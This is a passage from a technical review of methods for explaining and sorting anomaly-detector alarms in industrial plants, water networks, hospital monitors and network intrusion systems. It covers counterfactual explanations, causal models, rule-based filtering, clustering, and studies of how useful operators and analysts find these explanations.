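On SWaT, the version with the autoencoder placed 54% of the true causes among its top three signals, compared with 39% for ShaTS and 5.5% for Kernel SHAP. All three were applied to the same detector, which was trained only on normal data. Picking three of about 50 signals at random would find roughly 6%, so Kernel SHAP did no better than chance. The new method also outperformed ShaTS with four other detectors, in some cases by smaller margins. These figures are also averages over windows that contained real anomalies.

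Mishra and colleagues also derive a limit on how far their shares can differ from those obtained with an ordinary baseline, which ignores the other sensors. The difference is at most L × W₁, where L measures how steeply the score can change with the sensor's readings and W₁ is the distance between the sensor's overall range of normal behaviour and its normal behaviour given what the other sensors are doing. The choice of baseline therefore matters little for a sensor that is independent of the rest, but it can matter a great deal for one tightly coupled to them, as most sensors in a process plant are. The limit doesn't show which share is closer to the true cause.

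A matched baseline should help with false alarms in operating modes that are rare but present in the training data, because it compares the alarm with normal operation in the same mode instead of with an average day. It cannot help with a mode missing from the training data, such as the monthly cleaning cycle, because the nearest normal windows then come from another mode, and the attribution will list the differences between the two modes as if they were faults. The method already computes the distance from the alarm window to its nearest neighbours, which could be used to warn the operator that the baseline doesn't fit.

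## Asking what change would cancel the alarm

A counterfactual explanation is the input nearest to the observed one whose score doesn't pass the alarm threshold. If f is the anomaly score, x the observed input, τ the threshold and d a measure of distance, the counterfactual x′ solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ τ

Software usually solves a softer version of the problem by minimising cost(x′) + λ × d(x, x′), where cost(x′) falls as the score falls and λ sets how much closeness matters. If the monitor has gradients, the software starts from the observed reading and changes it in small steps until the alarm clears.

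The three-sensor reading (3, 3, 0) scores 6 because the monitor compares each sensor with the mean of all three. The score is zero only when all three values equal the same number c. Minimizing the total absolute change, |3 − c| + |3 − c| + |c|, gives c = 3, so the reading becomes (3, 3, 3) and only sensor 3 changes. Minimizing the total squared change gives c = 2, so the reading becomes (2, 2, 2) and all three sensors change.

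The distance measure therefore affects which sensors are blamed. Minimising absolute change tends to leave most signals unchanged, which suits a plant where one component fails at a time. Minimising squared change tends to produce several small corrections instead of one large one, which suits noise spread over all the sensors. An engineer can also give some changes less weight than others. If sensors 1 and 2 share an old power supply and she counts changes to them at a third of their size, the smallest weighted correction becomes (0, 0, 0), which puts the blame on those two. An independent gauge on sensor 3 would show which explanation is right. If it reads 3, sensor 3 is stuck, and if it reads 0, the other two are wrong.

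In practice the threshold is above zero, and the nearest counterfactual only just reaches it. With a threshold of 1.5, the least absolute change gives (3, 3, 1.5), so the alarm clears while sensor 3 still reads half as much as the other two. The counterfactual lies at the limit of what raises no alarm, so an operator shouldn't treat it as an estimate of the correct reading.

ARCANA, a method that Roelofs and colleagues developed for autoencoders monitoring wind turbines, builds in the preference for few changes. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) applies it to heating equipment and gives the formula:

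minimise (1 − α) × ½ × (squared reconstruction error of x′) + α × (total absolute change from x to x′)

The method averages the size of each signal's correction over the alarm and reports the three signals with the largest corrections. The result depends on α. For the three-sensor reading, α = 0.5 again gives (3, 3, 1.5), while any α above two-thirds gives no correction. The method assumes that a fault disturbs only a few signals, which is reasonable soon after the fault begins but less so once the disturbance has spread. According to the survey *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), ARCANA could identify sensors relevant to known turbine faults even when those sensors could not be identified from the reconstruction errors.

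### Keeping the changed input possible

The basic problem allows x′ to be a reading that the plant could never produce, such as a pump that is 40% on or a tank whose level jumps a metre in a second. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on maintenance forecasts, lists the properties that a counterfactual for a time series must preserve, which are the dependence of each value on earlier ones, the smoothness of the signals, and the relations between signals. A method that treats a window of readings as a flat list of numbers can clear an alarm by changing a single value, which leaves a spike in the record.

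Engineers can add these requirements to the minimisation. Limits keep each signal within its physical range, and a rule can restrict a valve to open or closed. Penalising differences between the changes at neighbouring time steps keeps the correction smooth. A balance equation can require the rise in a tank's level to match the flow in minus the flow out.

The program can also limit its search to sequences produced by a generative model trained on real recordings. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and reports counterfactuals 18.7% more plausible than those of existing methods, and the best interpretability scores in a study with human participants. Its data were the paths of handwritten letters and radar recordings of hand gestures. In both cases, the model being explained assigns each input to one of several known classes, so the results may not carry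 over to a monitor trained only on normal operation.

A counterfactual that breaks the laws of physics can still describe the monitor accurately. If raising a flow reading while the pump is off clears the alarm, the monitor has not learned how the two are related. An engineer repairing the monitor would want to know that, but an operator looking for the fault needs a counterfactual restricted to physically possible changes.

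Even with constraints, several counterfactuals can be about equally close to the original input, so some methods present a varied set. For (3, 3, 0), the set could contain both (3, 3, 3) and (0, 0, 0).

### One explanation for many detectors

The ambiguity gets worse when a monitor consists of many detectors, because each can have a different nearest counterfactual. Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2022), in *One Explanation to Rule them All*, look for a single changed input that satisfies all of them:

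minimise d(x, x′) + λ × Σ ξᵢ subject to |fᵢ(x′) − yᵢ| ≤ δᵢ + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every detector i

Here fᵢ is the detector's prediction, yᵢ the value it should give and δᵢ the permitted error. The terms ξᵢ allow a detector to exceed its permitted error, with a penalty, because there may be no input that keeps every detector within its limit.

The researchers tested this on a simulated water network with 29 pressure sensors and two flow sensors. A linear regression predicts each pressure from recent readings of all the other sensors, and the monitor raises an alarm when any prediction is too far off. They simulated 434 periods of three months, each with one faulty pressure sensor. The faults were a constant offset, an offset proportional to the pressure, added noise, a power failure that sets the reading to zero, and a slow drift. After each alarm, they computed the shared counterfactual and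 named the sensor with the largest proposed change as the faulty one. They identified the correct sensor in 97% of cases.

The baseline computed a separate counterfactual for each regression, took the sensor that each one changed most, and chose the most common one. It never found the faulty sensor. The separate counterfactuals changed very few readings and almost always pointed to the same wrong sensor. This is probably because the smallest total absolute change that moves a linear regression's output by a given amount always falls on the input with the largest coefficient, whichever sensor has failed. Requiring one change to satisfy all 29 regressions removes most of the freedom to choose a sensor this way.

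The baseline was never right, so it was easy to beat. Artelt and colleagues did not report how often the sensor with the largest prediction error was the faulty one, a comparison that would have been harder to beat and taken less computation. Every simulation contained exactly one fault, and the detector raised no false alarms, so the experiment shows only that a shared counterfactual can locate a single faulty sensor in a nearly linear system.

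### Time series and sensor graphs

A counterfactual that alters every signal slightly is hard to use for diagnosis. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2024) therefore first select the signals that have a large reconstruction error for more than 90% of the alarm window, and allow only these to change. They tested the method on a pump rig with eight signals and a truck with eleven.

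Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network*, use a monitor that learns which sensors behave alike and links them in a graph. They let the program change the two sensors with the highest anomaly scores and one sensor linked to them. Their data came from the SWaT and WADI water testbeds.

| Data | Signals the program may change | Alarms cancelled | Share of signals changed |
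|---|---|---|---|
| Pump rig | all | 72% | 100% |
| Pump rig | selected | 67% | 16% |
| Truck | all | 93% | 99% |
| Truck | selected | 99% | 17% |
| SWaT | all | 90% | 77% |
| SWaT | selected | 97% | 5% |
| WADI | all | 51% | 16% |
| WADI | selected | 57% | 1% |

Selecting signals makes the explanations much shorter and, except on the pump rig, cancels more alarms. The explanations are short partly because the method for SWaT and WADI can alter at most three sensors. On WADI, the method still fails to cancel 43% of the alarms, so the operator gets no counterfactual for them.

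The graph itself contributes little. On SWaT, changing only the two highest-scoring sensors cancelled 96.8% of alarms, and letting the program also change a linked sensor raised this to 97.4%. On WADI, adding the linked sensor made the result very slightly worse. These differences are too small to support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that knowing the system's structure is crucial.

Both studies also tested the monitor's own reconstruction as the counterfactual. Srinivasan and colleagues expected the reconstruction to always clear the alarm because it should look like normal data, and in their tests it did. With the graph-based monitor on WADI, however, it cleared only 0.2% of alarms. An engineer showing operators the reconstruction as an example of normal behaviour should run it through the monitor first.

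In an appendix, Srinivasan and colleagues report results separately for true and false alarms, which few studies of explanation do. On the pump rig, the monitor raised an alarm for 2,788 windows with a fault and 1,573 without one. The method cancelled 1,885 of the true alarms and 1,068 of the false ones, or 68% of each. An operator therefore can't judge whether an alarm is real by whether the method finds a counterfactual. The size of the required change or the signals involved might be more informative, but the appendix doesn't break these down. The truck monitor raised no false alarms, so the same comparison isn't possible for it.

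Individual cases show how a counterfactual could help an operator. In one alarm on the truck, signal 7 had gone flat, though it normally follows signal 8 almost exactly. The counterfactual made it follow signal 8 again, and the researchers concluded that the sensor was broken. In an alarm caused by an unbalanced rotor on the pump rig, the counterfactual reduced the vibration at two accelerometers. Neither study measured how often the changed signals were the ones at fault.

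### Changing an input and changing the system

Shi and colleagues illustrate their method with an attack on SWaT in which the attackers forged only one reading, setting the flow meter FIT401 to zero, and this caused the pump P501 to switch off. The counterfactual raises the flow reading and turns the pump back on, and the researchers note that the two are physically related. The pump would have kept running without the forgery, but the counterfactual has to change both readings because the monitor treats them as separate inputs.

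To find out what caused an alarm, an engineer has to ask what would have happened in the plant if one thing had been different. To answer this with a causal model, she first infers the unobserved conditions from the observed readings. She then sets the suspected cause X to a different value x, regardless of what its usual causes would have made it. Researchers write this intervention as do(X = x). Finally, she recomputes everything that depends on X and runs the monitor on the result.

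Suppose each of the three sensors reads the true quantity plus its own error. If the true quantity is 3 and the readings are (3, 3, 0), sensor 3 has an error of −3. Removing this error gives (3, 3, 3), and the alarm disappears. If the true quantity is 0, sensor 3 has no error, so the alarm stays. The causal model makes the question precise, but answering it still requires finding out the true quantity.

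A simulation can show whether removing a suspected fault would cancel the alarm, without fitted equations. The engineer runs it twice from the same starting state with the same random disturbances, once with the fault and once without, and gives both outputs to the monitor. If the alarm appears only in the run with the fault, that supports the suspicion. If it appears in both runs, the monitor would have raised it without the fault, as it might during a cleaning cycle missing from its training data. When two faults are each enough to raise the alarm, removing either one leaves it in place, so the engineer also has to try removing both. These comparisons assume that the simulation behaves like the plant.

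In *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025) propose calibrating a digital model of the network to real measurements, then using it to simulate leaks and sensor faults as training examples. A leak adds an outflow to the equation that balances the water at a junction, so the pressures around it change too. A sensor fault adds an error to one measurement without affecting the water itself. They compute a counterfactual for each simulated event, which they call a fingerprint, and train a classifier to tell leaks from sensor faults using these fingerprints. The classifier can only learn the events in the simulation, which so far does not include faulty valves and pumps or unusual water consumption.

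Fault injection takes fewer resources. Researchers alter part of a real recording and keep the original for comparison. This works when the rest of the system would not have reacted to the altered reading. Setting FIT401 to zero in an existing SWaT recording does not meet this condition, because the recording would still show P501 running, a combination that the real attack on FIT401 never produced in the plant.

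### Hospital alarms with a known clean version

Bedside heart monitors suit this approach better, because altering a recorded signal does not alter the patient's heartbeat. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) uses 627 intensive-care recordings, each containing an alarm that experts labelled true or false. Each recording includes an ECG, which measures the heart's electrical activity, and an optical measurement of the pulse. The researchers inserted attacks into 1,173 ten-second windows and kept the clean version of each. Some attacks added spikes, drifts or offsets, and others replayed earlier data.

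They treat a medical event as an intervention on the patient's state and an attack as an intervention on the measurement. A medical event should therefore appear in both signals, whereas an attack on one signal leaves the other unchanged. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, since sensors differ in delay and noise.

They ran the same alarm rules on the clean and attacked versions of each window. The rules cover a stopped heartbeat and a very slow or very fast heart rate. The attack created any alarm that appears only in the attacked version and suppressed any that appears only in the clean version. These results are exact for the chosen rules and don't require a causal model of the patient.

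One version of the alarm used only the ECG, and the other required the ECG and pulse signals to agree. Requiring agreement removed most false alarms. For a stopped heartbeat, the ECG version repeated 52% of the bedside monitor's false alarms, compared with 4.5% for the combined version. The share of real alarms raised also fell, from 88% to 65%. Requiring agreement also made attacks easier. An attacker with access to only the pulse signal could suppress 38% of the alarms that the combined version would have raised by replaying two seconds of old data. Replaying old data in both signals suppressed 48%, and none of the anomaly detectors in the study did much better than chance at detecting it. The suppression figures are rough because they come from only 47 original windows.

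Ugwuabonyi and Perkins also trained a classifier to say whether a window contained a medical event, a sensor fault or an attack. It recognised attacks well but identified only 2 of 92 medical events and labelled 71 as attacks. When the researchers added a separate class for the monitor's false alarms, the classifier recognised none of them. More examples of medical events improved the results somewhat, so scarce data explains part of the failure. The classifier also has to work from the observed signal alone, as a clinician would, because the clean version exists only in the benchmark.

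The method can show whether an alarm would have occurred without the attack, but only for attacks that the researchers inserted. The recordings contain no version of the same patient without the medical event, and no corrected version of the 396 alarms that experts had labelled false. The benchmark could help researchers evaluate methods of tracing alarms to their causes, but so far they have tried only a simple one, which picks the signal with the higher anomaly score. It was right for 86% of attacks on a single signal but only 54% of replays, where guessing would give 50%.

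### A causal model of a water plant

In *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025) learn a causal model of the whole plant from its recordings. Their program first looks for signals that help predict one another over time. It then uses statistical tests to remove links that other signals can explain, and fits an equation for each signal based on its direct causes. A signal's anomaly score is the gap between its observed value and the value expected from those causes, divided by the usual size of the gap. To find the root cause of an alarm, the program sets each signal in the model to its abnormal value and then to a normal one, and compares the predicted anomaly scores for the whole plant.

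This should reduce false alarms that come from misleading correlations. For example, flow and pressure may move together only because both depend on whether the plant is filtering or cleaning its filters. A causal model that includes this mode can account for a change in it. But if the mode is missing from the data, the program may wrongly treat the correlation as a direct link. Homaei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want engineers to check the links. On SWaT, 91% of the links they could check against known physics were consistent with it.

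The paper claims 74% fewer false positives than correlation-based methods, but its table of results for SWaT doesn't support that figure. The number of false positives is proportional to recall × (1 − precision) / precision, so the reduction is about 72% against the weakest method in the table and 49% against InterFusion, which the paper calls the best baseline. Two other methods in the table, both already using causal information, score higher than InterFusion, and the reduction against them is about 34% and 22%. The causal model still has the best result on every measure in the table, but by a much smaller margin than the 74% figure suggests.

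For root causes, the program ranked the right component first in 78% of cases, compared with 49% for integrated gradients and 45% for SHAP. As in the earlier attribution tests, these figures cover only attacks. Homaei and colleagues also report that better sensor monitoring would have reduced the success of attacks by 73%. They calculated this in the fitted model and did not test it on a plant with the extra monitoring, so the figure is only as reliable as the model's equations. Better evidence comes from 23 operator interventions in the recordings, whose outcomes the model predicted with 92% to 96% accuracy. But these were routine operations, which do not show how the plant would respond to an attack. The model also assumes that causal relations stay the same, which replacing equipment could change. The code is not public, so other researchers cannot easily check these results.

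### A cause that changed after one more test

Even in a simulation where every event is visible, the cause a program finds depends on which situations it has recorded. *Using Virtual Prototypes for Causal Fault Explanation at System Level* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) simulates a simple rule-based wind-turbine controller. Wind speed ranges from 0 (none) to 4 (storm), and the controller turns the blades out of the wind in a storm. A safety rule requires the rotor speed to stay below 4. The program records the states the simulation passes through and searches for the shortest sequence of events that always leads to a violation.

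In the first two test runs, the only storm came directly after medium wind, and the rotor went too fast. The program gave the cause as wind speed 4, the storm level. The researchers then added a run in which the wind rose through each level in turn, and the rotor stayed within its limit. Now the program gave the cause as a jump from medium wind to a storm. The sudden change had not given the blades enough time to turn. The first explanation would have led an engineer to think the turbine could not cope with storms, while the second points to the slow blades.

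The program checks that a violation always follows the supposed cause, but only in the behaviour recorded so far. It also doesn't check whether the violation could happen without that cause. A second event might lead to the same excessive speed, so preventing sudden storms would not necessarily make the turbine safe. Dominik and Drechsler present the work as a proof of concept, and the model in this example had only 53 states. They suggest using each supposed cause to choose the next test. An engineer investigating an alarm could similarly simulate the suspected condition in several situations and check whether the alarm follows each time.

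## Sorting alarms by their explanations

The methods described so far explain one alarm at a time, so an engineer who receives a hundred alarms still has to read a hundred explanations. Software can reduce this work by using the explanations to sort the alarms. It can keep only the alarms that match a known pattern, group alarms with similar explanations so a person checks each group once, or store a reviewer's verdict and apply it to similar alarms later. Each procedure relies on alarms with similar explanations having similar causes.

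### Keeping the alarms that match a rule

*Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods* (Himmelhuber, Dold and colleagues, 2022) tests a rule-based filter on an industrial demonstration rig. The rig has a conveyor belt, a camera and a controller, and shares a network with application servers and developers' computers. Each event becomes a link in a graph, such as "App4 reads the variable HardwareRevision". A graph neural network trained on normal operation estimates how likely each new link is, and the monitor raises an alarm for unlikely ones.

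To filter these alarms, a program called GNNExplainer finds the part of the graph that most influenced the network's score. Another program, DL-Learner, compares suspicious events with normal ones and learns logical rules that separate them. A reasoner then checks whether any rule applies to the alarm, and the filter drops the alarm if none does. Finally, the software compares the matching rule with the part of the graph that GNNExplainer found. Their overlap, called fidelity, measures how well the rule describes what the network computed.

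One rule covers events where App4 accesses a variable whose data type is not a real number. App4 normally reads numerical measurements, so a request for text, such as a serial number or firmware version, could come from an attacker looking for weaknesses.

The researchers triggered 11 kinds of suspicious activity on the rig. The monitor raised 105 alarms, 41 of them false. DL-Learner produced 16 rules.

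| Alarms kept | Total | True | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 105 | 64 | 41 | 61% | 100% |
| Alarms matching a rule | 78 | 64 | 14 | 82% | 100% |
| Alarms matching a rule with fidelity above zero | 42 | 39 | 3 | 93% | 61% |

Precision is the share of the remaining alarms that are true. Recall here is the share of the 64 true alarms that remain, so it doesn't count attacks that never raised an alarm. Requiring a matching rule removed 27 false alarms and kept every true one. Requiring positive fidelity as well removed 93% of the false alarms but also removed 25 of the 64 true ones (39%).

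Most of the lost alarms concerned network scans. The fidelity requirement kept only 4 of the 18 true scan alarms, but all the true alarms about remote logins and misused credentials. (The breakdown by type adds up to 63 true alarms instead of 64.) One of the rules for scans refers to port 22, the port for remote logins, and the scanning computer had tried that port instead of its usual one. Low fidelity means that the rule and GNNExplainer point to different parts of the event. This can happen even when the alarm is true, if the monitor is right for a reason the rule leaves out. Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest using fidelity to decide which alarms to examine first, which is safer than deleting the low-fidelity ones.

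The rule filter's perfect recall is weaker evidence than it looks, because DL-Learner built the rules from the monitor's ranking of the test events, and the researchers describe no separate set of alarms for testing them. An alarm that helped create a rule will naturally match it. Some rules also name a particular application, so they wouldn't match the same attack from a different one. Even on independent data, a filter that kept all 64 true alarms could still lose almost 5% of true alarms in the long run, and the uncertainty is larger here because the 64 alarms come from only a few kinds of activity.

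The filter is also designed to drop any alarm that matches no rule, so it could discard a true alarm when a monitor trained on normal data detects a new kind of attack. The experiment couldn't measure this loss because every true alarm in it matched a rule. A better test would be to learn the rules from ten kinds of activity and count how many alarms about the eleventh pass the filter.

The rig also produced a much larger share of true alarms than most plants would. In the earlier example of 9 true and 100 false alarms, the same removal rates would leave all 9 true alarms and 34 false ones, so only 21% of the remaining alarms would be real. Adding the fidelity requirement would raise this to about 43% but lose three or four of the nine real faults.

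### Grouping similar explanations

Software can group alarms with similar explanations without discarding any, and a person then investigates a few from each group. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues) describes a dashboard of this kind, built for a 900-megawatt unit of the Boxberg coal power plant in Germany. The monitor is an autoencoder, and the dashboard treats its reconstruction errors for all the signals as a "fingerprint" of the anomaly. A clustering program groups similar fingerprints, so when an operator selects an anomaly, the dashboard highlights earlier ones like it. If a field operator traced a similar anomaly to a clogged coal mill two weeks earlier, the mill is a sensible place to check first.

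A group can also reveal a cause that would be hard to recognise from a single case. Ortiz and Boquien (2025), in *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra*, found an example in astronomy. They trained an autoencoder, the same type of monitor that engineers use in plants, on galaxy spectra, which record how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength. They used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. To explain a high score, they divided the spectrum into segments, made 5,000 copies with random segments dimmed by 10%, and used LIME to estimate how much each segment affected the score.

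They then grouped 1,818 of the most anomalous spectra by these explanations. They took the absolute value of each segment's weight and scaled every explanation to the same overall length, so two spectra counted as similar if the same segments mattered in both, regardless of how large their scores were. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the spectra into seven groups.

In two of the groups, with 55 and 78 spectra, the explanations gave the most weight to a bright line that oxygen emits at 500.7 nanometres. Part of this line was missing, and Ortiz and Boquien traced the gap to their own data processing. They had removed the band from 556.5 to 559 nanometres from every spectrum because the night sky glows at 557.7 nanometres. The expansion of the universe stretches the light of distant galaxies, and in these two groups it had moved the oxygen line to about 555 and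 560 nanometres, next to the edges of the removed band. Removing the band had therefore also removed some of the galaxies' own light. One such spectrum might have been dismissed as a bad measurement, but 133 spectra whose explanations highlighted the same line suggested a common cause.

Two other groups, totalling 441 spectra, contained mostly noise and isolated spikes. The remaining three groups contained galaxies with strong emission lines, which are real and scientifically interesting. Ortiz and Boquien described the groups from their average spectra and a visual check of the highest-ranked members, so they did not measure how many spectra in each group fit its description.

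Judging a group by a few examples is riskiest when its members have little in common. In one of the two noisy groups, the top-ranked spectra each had a single sharp spike at a different wavelength, and the average explanation did not highlight any particular wavelength. A rare but genuine object in such a group could go unnoticed if someone dismissed the whole group after looking at 20 examples. An engineer who groups alarms could miss a real fault in the same way, so she should check members from the edges of a group as well as typical ones.

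### Reusing earlier verdicts

Once a reviewer has judged an alarm, software can store her verdict with the alarm's explanation and apply it to similar alarms. *DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this for security monitors. Its Interpreter explains alarms, and its Distiller stores the verdicts.

The Interpreter searches for a counterfactual x′ and penalises each feature that it changes:

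minimise ‖x′ − x‖ + λ × (number of features that differ) subject to error(x′) < τ

Here error(x′) is the reconstruction error and τ is the alarm threshold. Gradients can't directly minimise a count of features, so the program alternates between two steps. It adjusts x′ to reduce the error, then estimates which features have the most effect and resets all the others to their observed values. The explanation is the difference between x and x′ in the K most important features.

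Han and colleagues applied the Interpreter to Kitsune, an intrusion detector that feeds more than 100 traffic statistics to a set of autoencoders. When an infected device scanned its local network, the Interpreter reported two signs of a scan. One address had sent about 100,000 packets within five seconds, compared with 10,000 in the counterfactual, and almost all the packets were the same length.

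The explanations of some false alarms contained impossible values, such as a correlation coefficient of about 10²⁸, when the maximum is 1. Kitsune's code approximated these statistics. Calculating them exactly reduced false alarms from 1,556 to 79, while true alarms fell only from 66,597 to 66,476.

#### How the Distiller matches an alarm

The Distiller divides the range of each feature into 20 intervals, so an explanation with K features becomes a sequence of K states, ordered by importance. It keeps two tables. One records how often each state follows another, and the other records how often each state leads to each verdict. For a new alarm with states s₁ to s_K, the match with verdict r is

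P(r) = (1/K) × Σ P₂(r | sᵢ) × P₁(s₂ | s₁) × … × P₁(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the K states, P₁ comes from the table of sequences and P₂ from the table of verdicts.

In the researchers' example, an analyst gives the label "scanning" to an alarm that has three states. A second alarm, which shares one of these states, matches "scanning" with a score of 0.33, and the analyst labels it "port scan". The shared state now leads to each label half the time, so each alarm matches its own label with a score of (1 + 1 + ½) / 3, or 0.83. The analyst can open the tables and correct an entry, which is much easier than correcting a neural network.

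Sorting alarms by their explanations only works if the same alarm gets the same explanation every time. Han and colleagues explained each alarm repeatedly and found that methods relying on random sampling, including LIME and LEMNA, often selected different features. Their method and DeepLIFT, which both work backwards through the network, were much more consistent.

#### Two kinds of false alarm

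When normal traffic scores just above the threshold, an analyst can label a few of the explanations as normal, and that label then applies to similar alarms. False alarms caused by drift have explanations containing state sequences that the Distiller has rarely or never recorded, so the Distiller can select these alarms for retraining the monitor. Retraining on 30% of the false alarms, chosen this way, removed more false alarms than retraining on a random 60%.

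A new kind of attack would also produce an unfamiliar sequence of states. The dataset's labels showed that the alarms selected in the experiment were false, but in practice an analyst would have to check this before retraining, or she might teach the monitor to accept the attack.

#### Results with labels in place of analysts

Han and colleagues used the dataset's labels as the verdicts, with no human reviewer. They stored 1,000 or 2,000 verdicts, 200 for each of five or ten attack types, and added ten false alarms labelled as normal. With five attack types, the share of normal traffic flagged fell from 8.2% for Kitsune alone to zero.

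The share of attacks detected rose at the same time, from 97.6% to 100%. A filter that only sorts alarms can't detect attacks that raised no alarm, so the Distiller apparently also judged traffic that Kitsune had not flagged. The comparison is therefore between a monitor trained only on normal traffic and a system that also has at least 1,000 labelled attacks, far more than many organisations have.

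With ten attack types, the results depended on explanation length. The F1 score in this table measures how well the Distiller assigned new examples to known attack types. The last column shows the share of attacks from an unfamiliar type that it labelled as unknown.

| Features per explanation | Normal traffic flagged | F1 on known attack types | Unfamiliar attacks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.78 | 52% |
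| 10 | 0.46% | 0.84 | 94% |
| 15 | 2.20% | 0.87 | 98% |

With short explanations, the Distiller gave almost no false alarms but recognised only about half of the unfamiliar attacks. Longer explanations give it more detail for telling attacks apart, but they also make it more likely that one state leads to conflicting verdicts. At every length, the Distiller detected more of the unfamiliar attacks than Kitsune alone, which detected 28%. These figures come from leaving out a single type of attack, and another type might give a different result.

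#### When a stored verdict is wrong

A verdict on an alarm can be right in one setting and wrong in another. *PUPAE* (Der, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) explains an anomaly by finding the simplest change that makes it resemble normal data. It tries several operations, including stretching the signal in time, ignoring part of it and smoothing it. If smoothing helps most, the explanation is "noise". In an insect-monitoring example, smoothing reduced the distance to the nearest normal pattern from 3.0 to 2.2, below the alarm threshold of about 2.4.

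Der and colleagues point out that noise in a heart recording usually comes from the power supply and is a major source of false alarms. But in some oil and gas operations, a short burst of noise can mean that bubbles are forming and collapsing in the liquid, which often precedes serious failure. A hospital can therefore reasonably dismiss alarms explained by noise, while a gas plant should investigate them first. The same problem can arise within one plant, for example if low flow usually means maintenance but occasionally means a blockage.

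An attacker who learns from the stored verdicts which explanations analysts have dismissed can also try to make an attack produce one of them. Han and colleagues tested whether small changes to an anomaly could alter its explanation. With a perturbation limit of 0.2, the similarity between the features selected before and after the attack stayed above 0.91. This shows that the explanation is hard to change, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to imitate a particular dismissed alarm.

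An engineer can limit these risks by continuing to review a random sample of the suppressed alarms. If she checks 100 and finds no real fault, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the suppressed alarms are real. She has to repeat the check as the plant changes.

### What operators find useful

All of these procedures leave some alarms for people to judge. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems how useful they would find a ranked list of suspect signals. They showed participants a sample list for an attack on the SWaT plant and varied its length and its error rate, the share of attacks for which the list omits the manipulated signal. Participants rated each combination of length and error rate from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The table gives the mean ratings, with error rates in brackets.

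| Signals shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 signals, which can never omit the right one, scored only 2.43. Participants also preferred shorter lists when the error rate was the same. At a 10% error rate, a list of five signals scored 4.14 and a list of 20 scored 3.14.

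The best current methods do not reach the low error rates that participants liked. On SWaT, the medium rates roughly match those of the combined method that Fung and colleagues recommend, and the high rates roughly match those of ranking by raw error. Participants would therefore rate a five-signal list from the combined method at about 2.57, between "slightly" and "moderately" useful.

Three participants said that false alarms sent them on "wild goose chases", but the survey didn't test whether a list would help. The sample output came from an attack, and participants didn't have to decide whether an alarm was real. The group was also small and varied, including security engineers, a consultant and a supervisor of unmanned vehicles, so its ratings may not match those of people who run plants day to day.

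Dix and colleagues interviewed five operators at Boxberg for about 15 minutes each and asked them to rate each part of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful). All five gave the highest rating to the chart of each sensor's contribution to the anomaly score, because it showed where to send a field operator. Most also gave the top rating to a graph comparing a signal's actual course with the monitor's reconstruction. The operators liked seeing related messages from the plant's conventional alarm system beside the anomaly, since they otherwise have to search for these by hand.

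The researchers intended the dashboard to help operators judge whether an anomaly was true or false, but the interviews recorded only opinions and did not measure how often operators judged correctly. The operators were most critical of the button for rejecting an anomaly. They worried that "chronic dissenters" would reject everything and cause the system to hide real anomalies later. They also expected colleagues to leave conflicting notes on the same anomaly. Both concerns apply to any system that reuses verdicts, including the Distiller, whose evaluation assumed that every verdict was correct.

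### Agreement with experts

Another way to evaluate explanations is to compare them with what experts consider important. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, did this at the security centre of Tallinn University of Technology. They trained a network to classify groups of intrusion alarms as important or irrelevant, using alarms that people had labelled. Analysts named five features that they rely on:

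- how often the detection rule behind the alarm fires per day
- how similar the alarm group is to others
- whether a clustering program considers it an outlier
- which detection rule fired
- how common that rule is among similar alarm groups

The researchers compared these features with the explanations from LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They report strong agreement, with DeepLIFT performing best across their quality measures. This is useful evidence that the classifier relies on sensible information. But a classifier can use the right features and still reach the wrong conclusion, and its explanation would match the analysts' features just as well. One of the five features is itself the output of a clustering program, so an explanation that cites it leaves the analyst to find out why the program marked an outlier.

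The labels record whether an alarm is relevant, not whether it is true. The "irrelevant" class contains false alarms but also real, low-priority threats, such as frequent scans for old weaknesses. High accuracy on these labels would therefore show that the classifier can prioritize alarms as the analysts do, but not how well it separates false alarms from real ones.

### Measuring decisions

Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, point out that both the monitor and the analyst can miss a fault. If the monitor detects 90% of faults and the analyst recognises 80% of the real alarms, together they find 72% of faults. An explanation can't increase the share of faults the monitor detects, but it might help the analyst recognise more of the real alarms.

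One approach is to show the analyst one feature at a time, with the most suspicious first, and count how many she needs to recognise a true anomaly. A better explanation needs fewer features. One method for ordering them starts with the feature whose value is least probable under the monitor's model of normal data, then keeps adding the feature that makes the whole set least probable. Because human analysts are expensive to test at scale, a classifier was trained on labelled data to simulate one.

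Counting the effort a simulated analyst needs to confirm an anomaly comes closer to measuring a decision than asking for ratings does, but it covers only true anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the same explanations may not help an analyst dismiss a normal case any faster, which is a serious limitation for sorting alarms because most alarms are false. A simulated analyst also can't show whether a person would accept a false alarm because its explanation sounds plausible.

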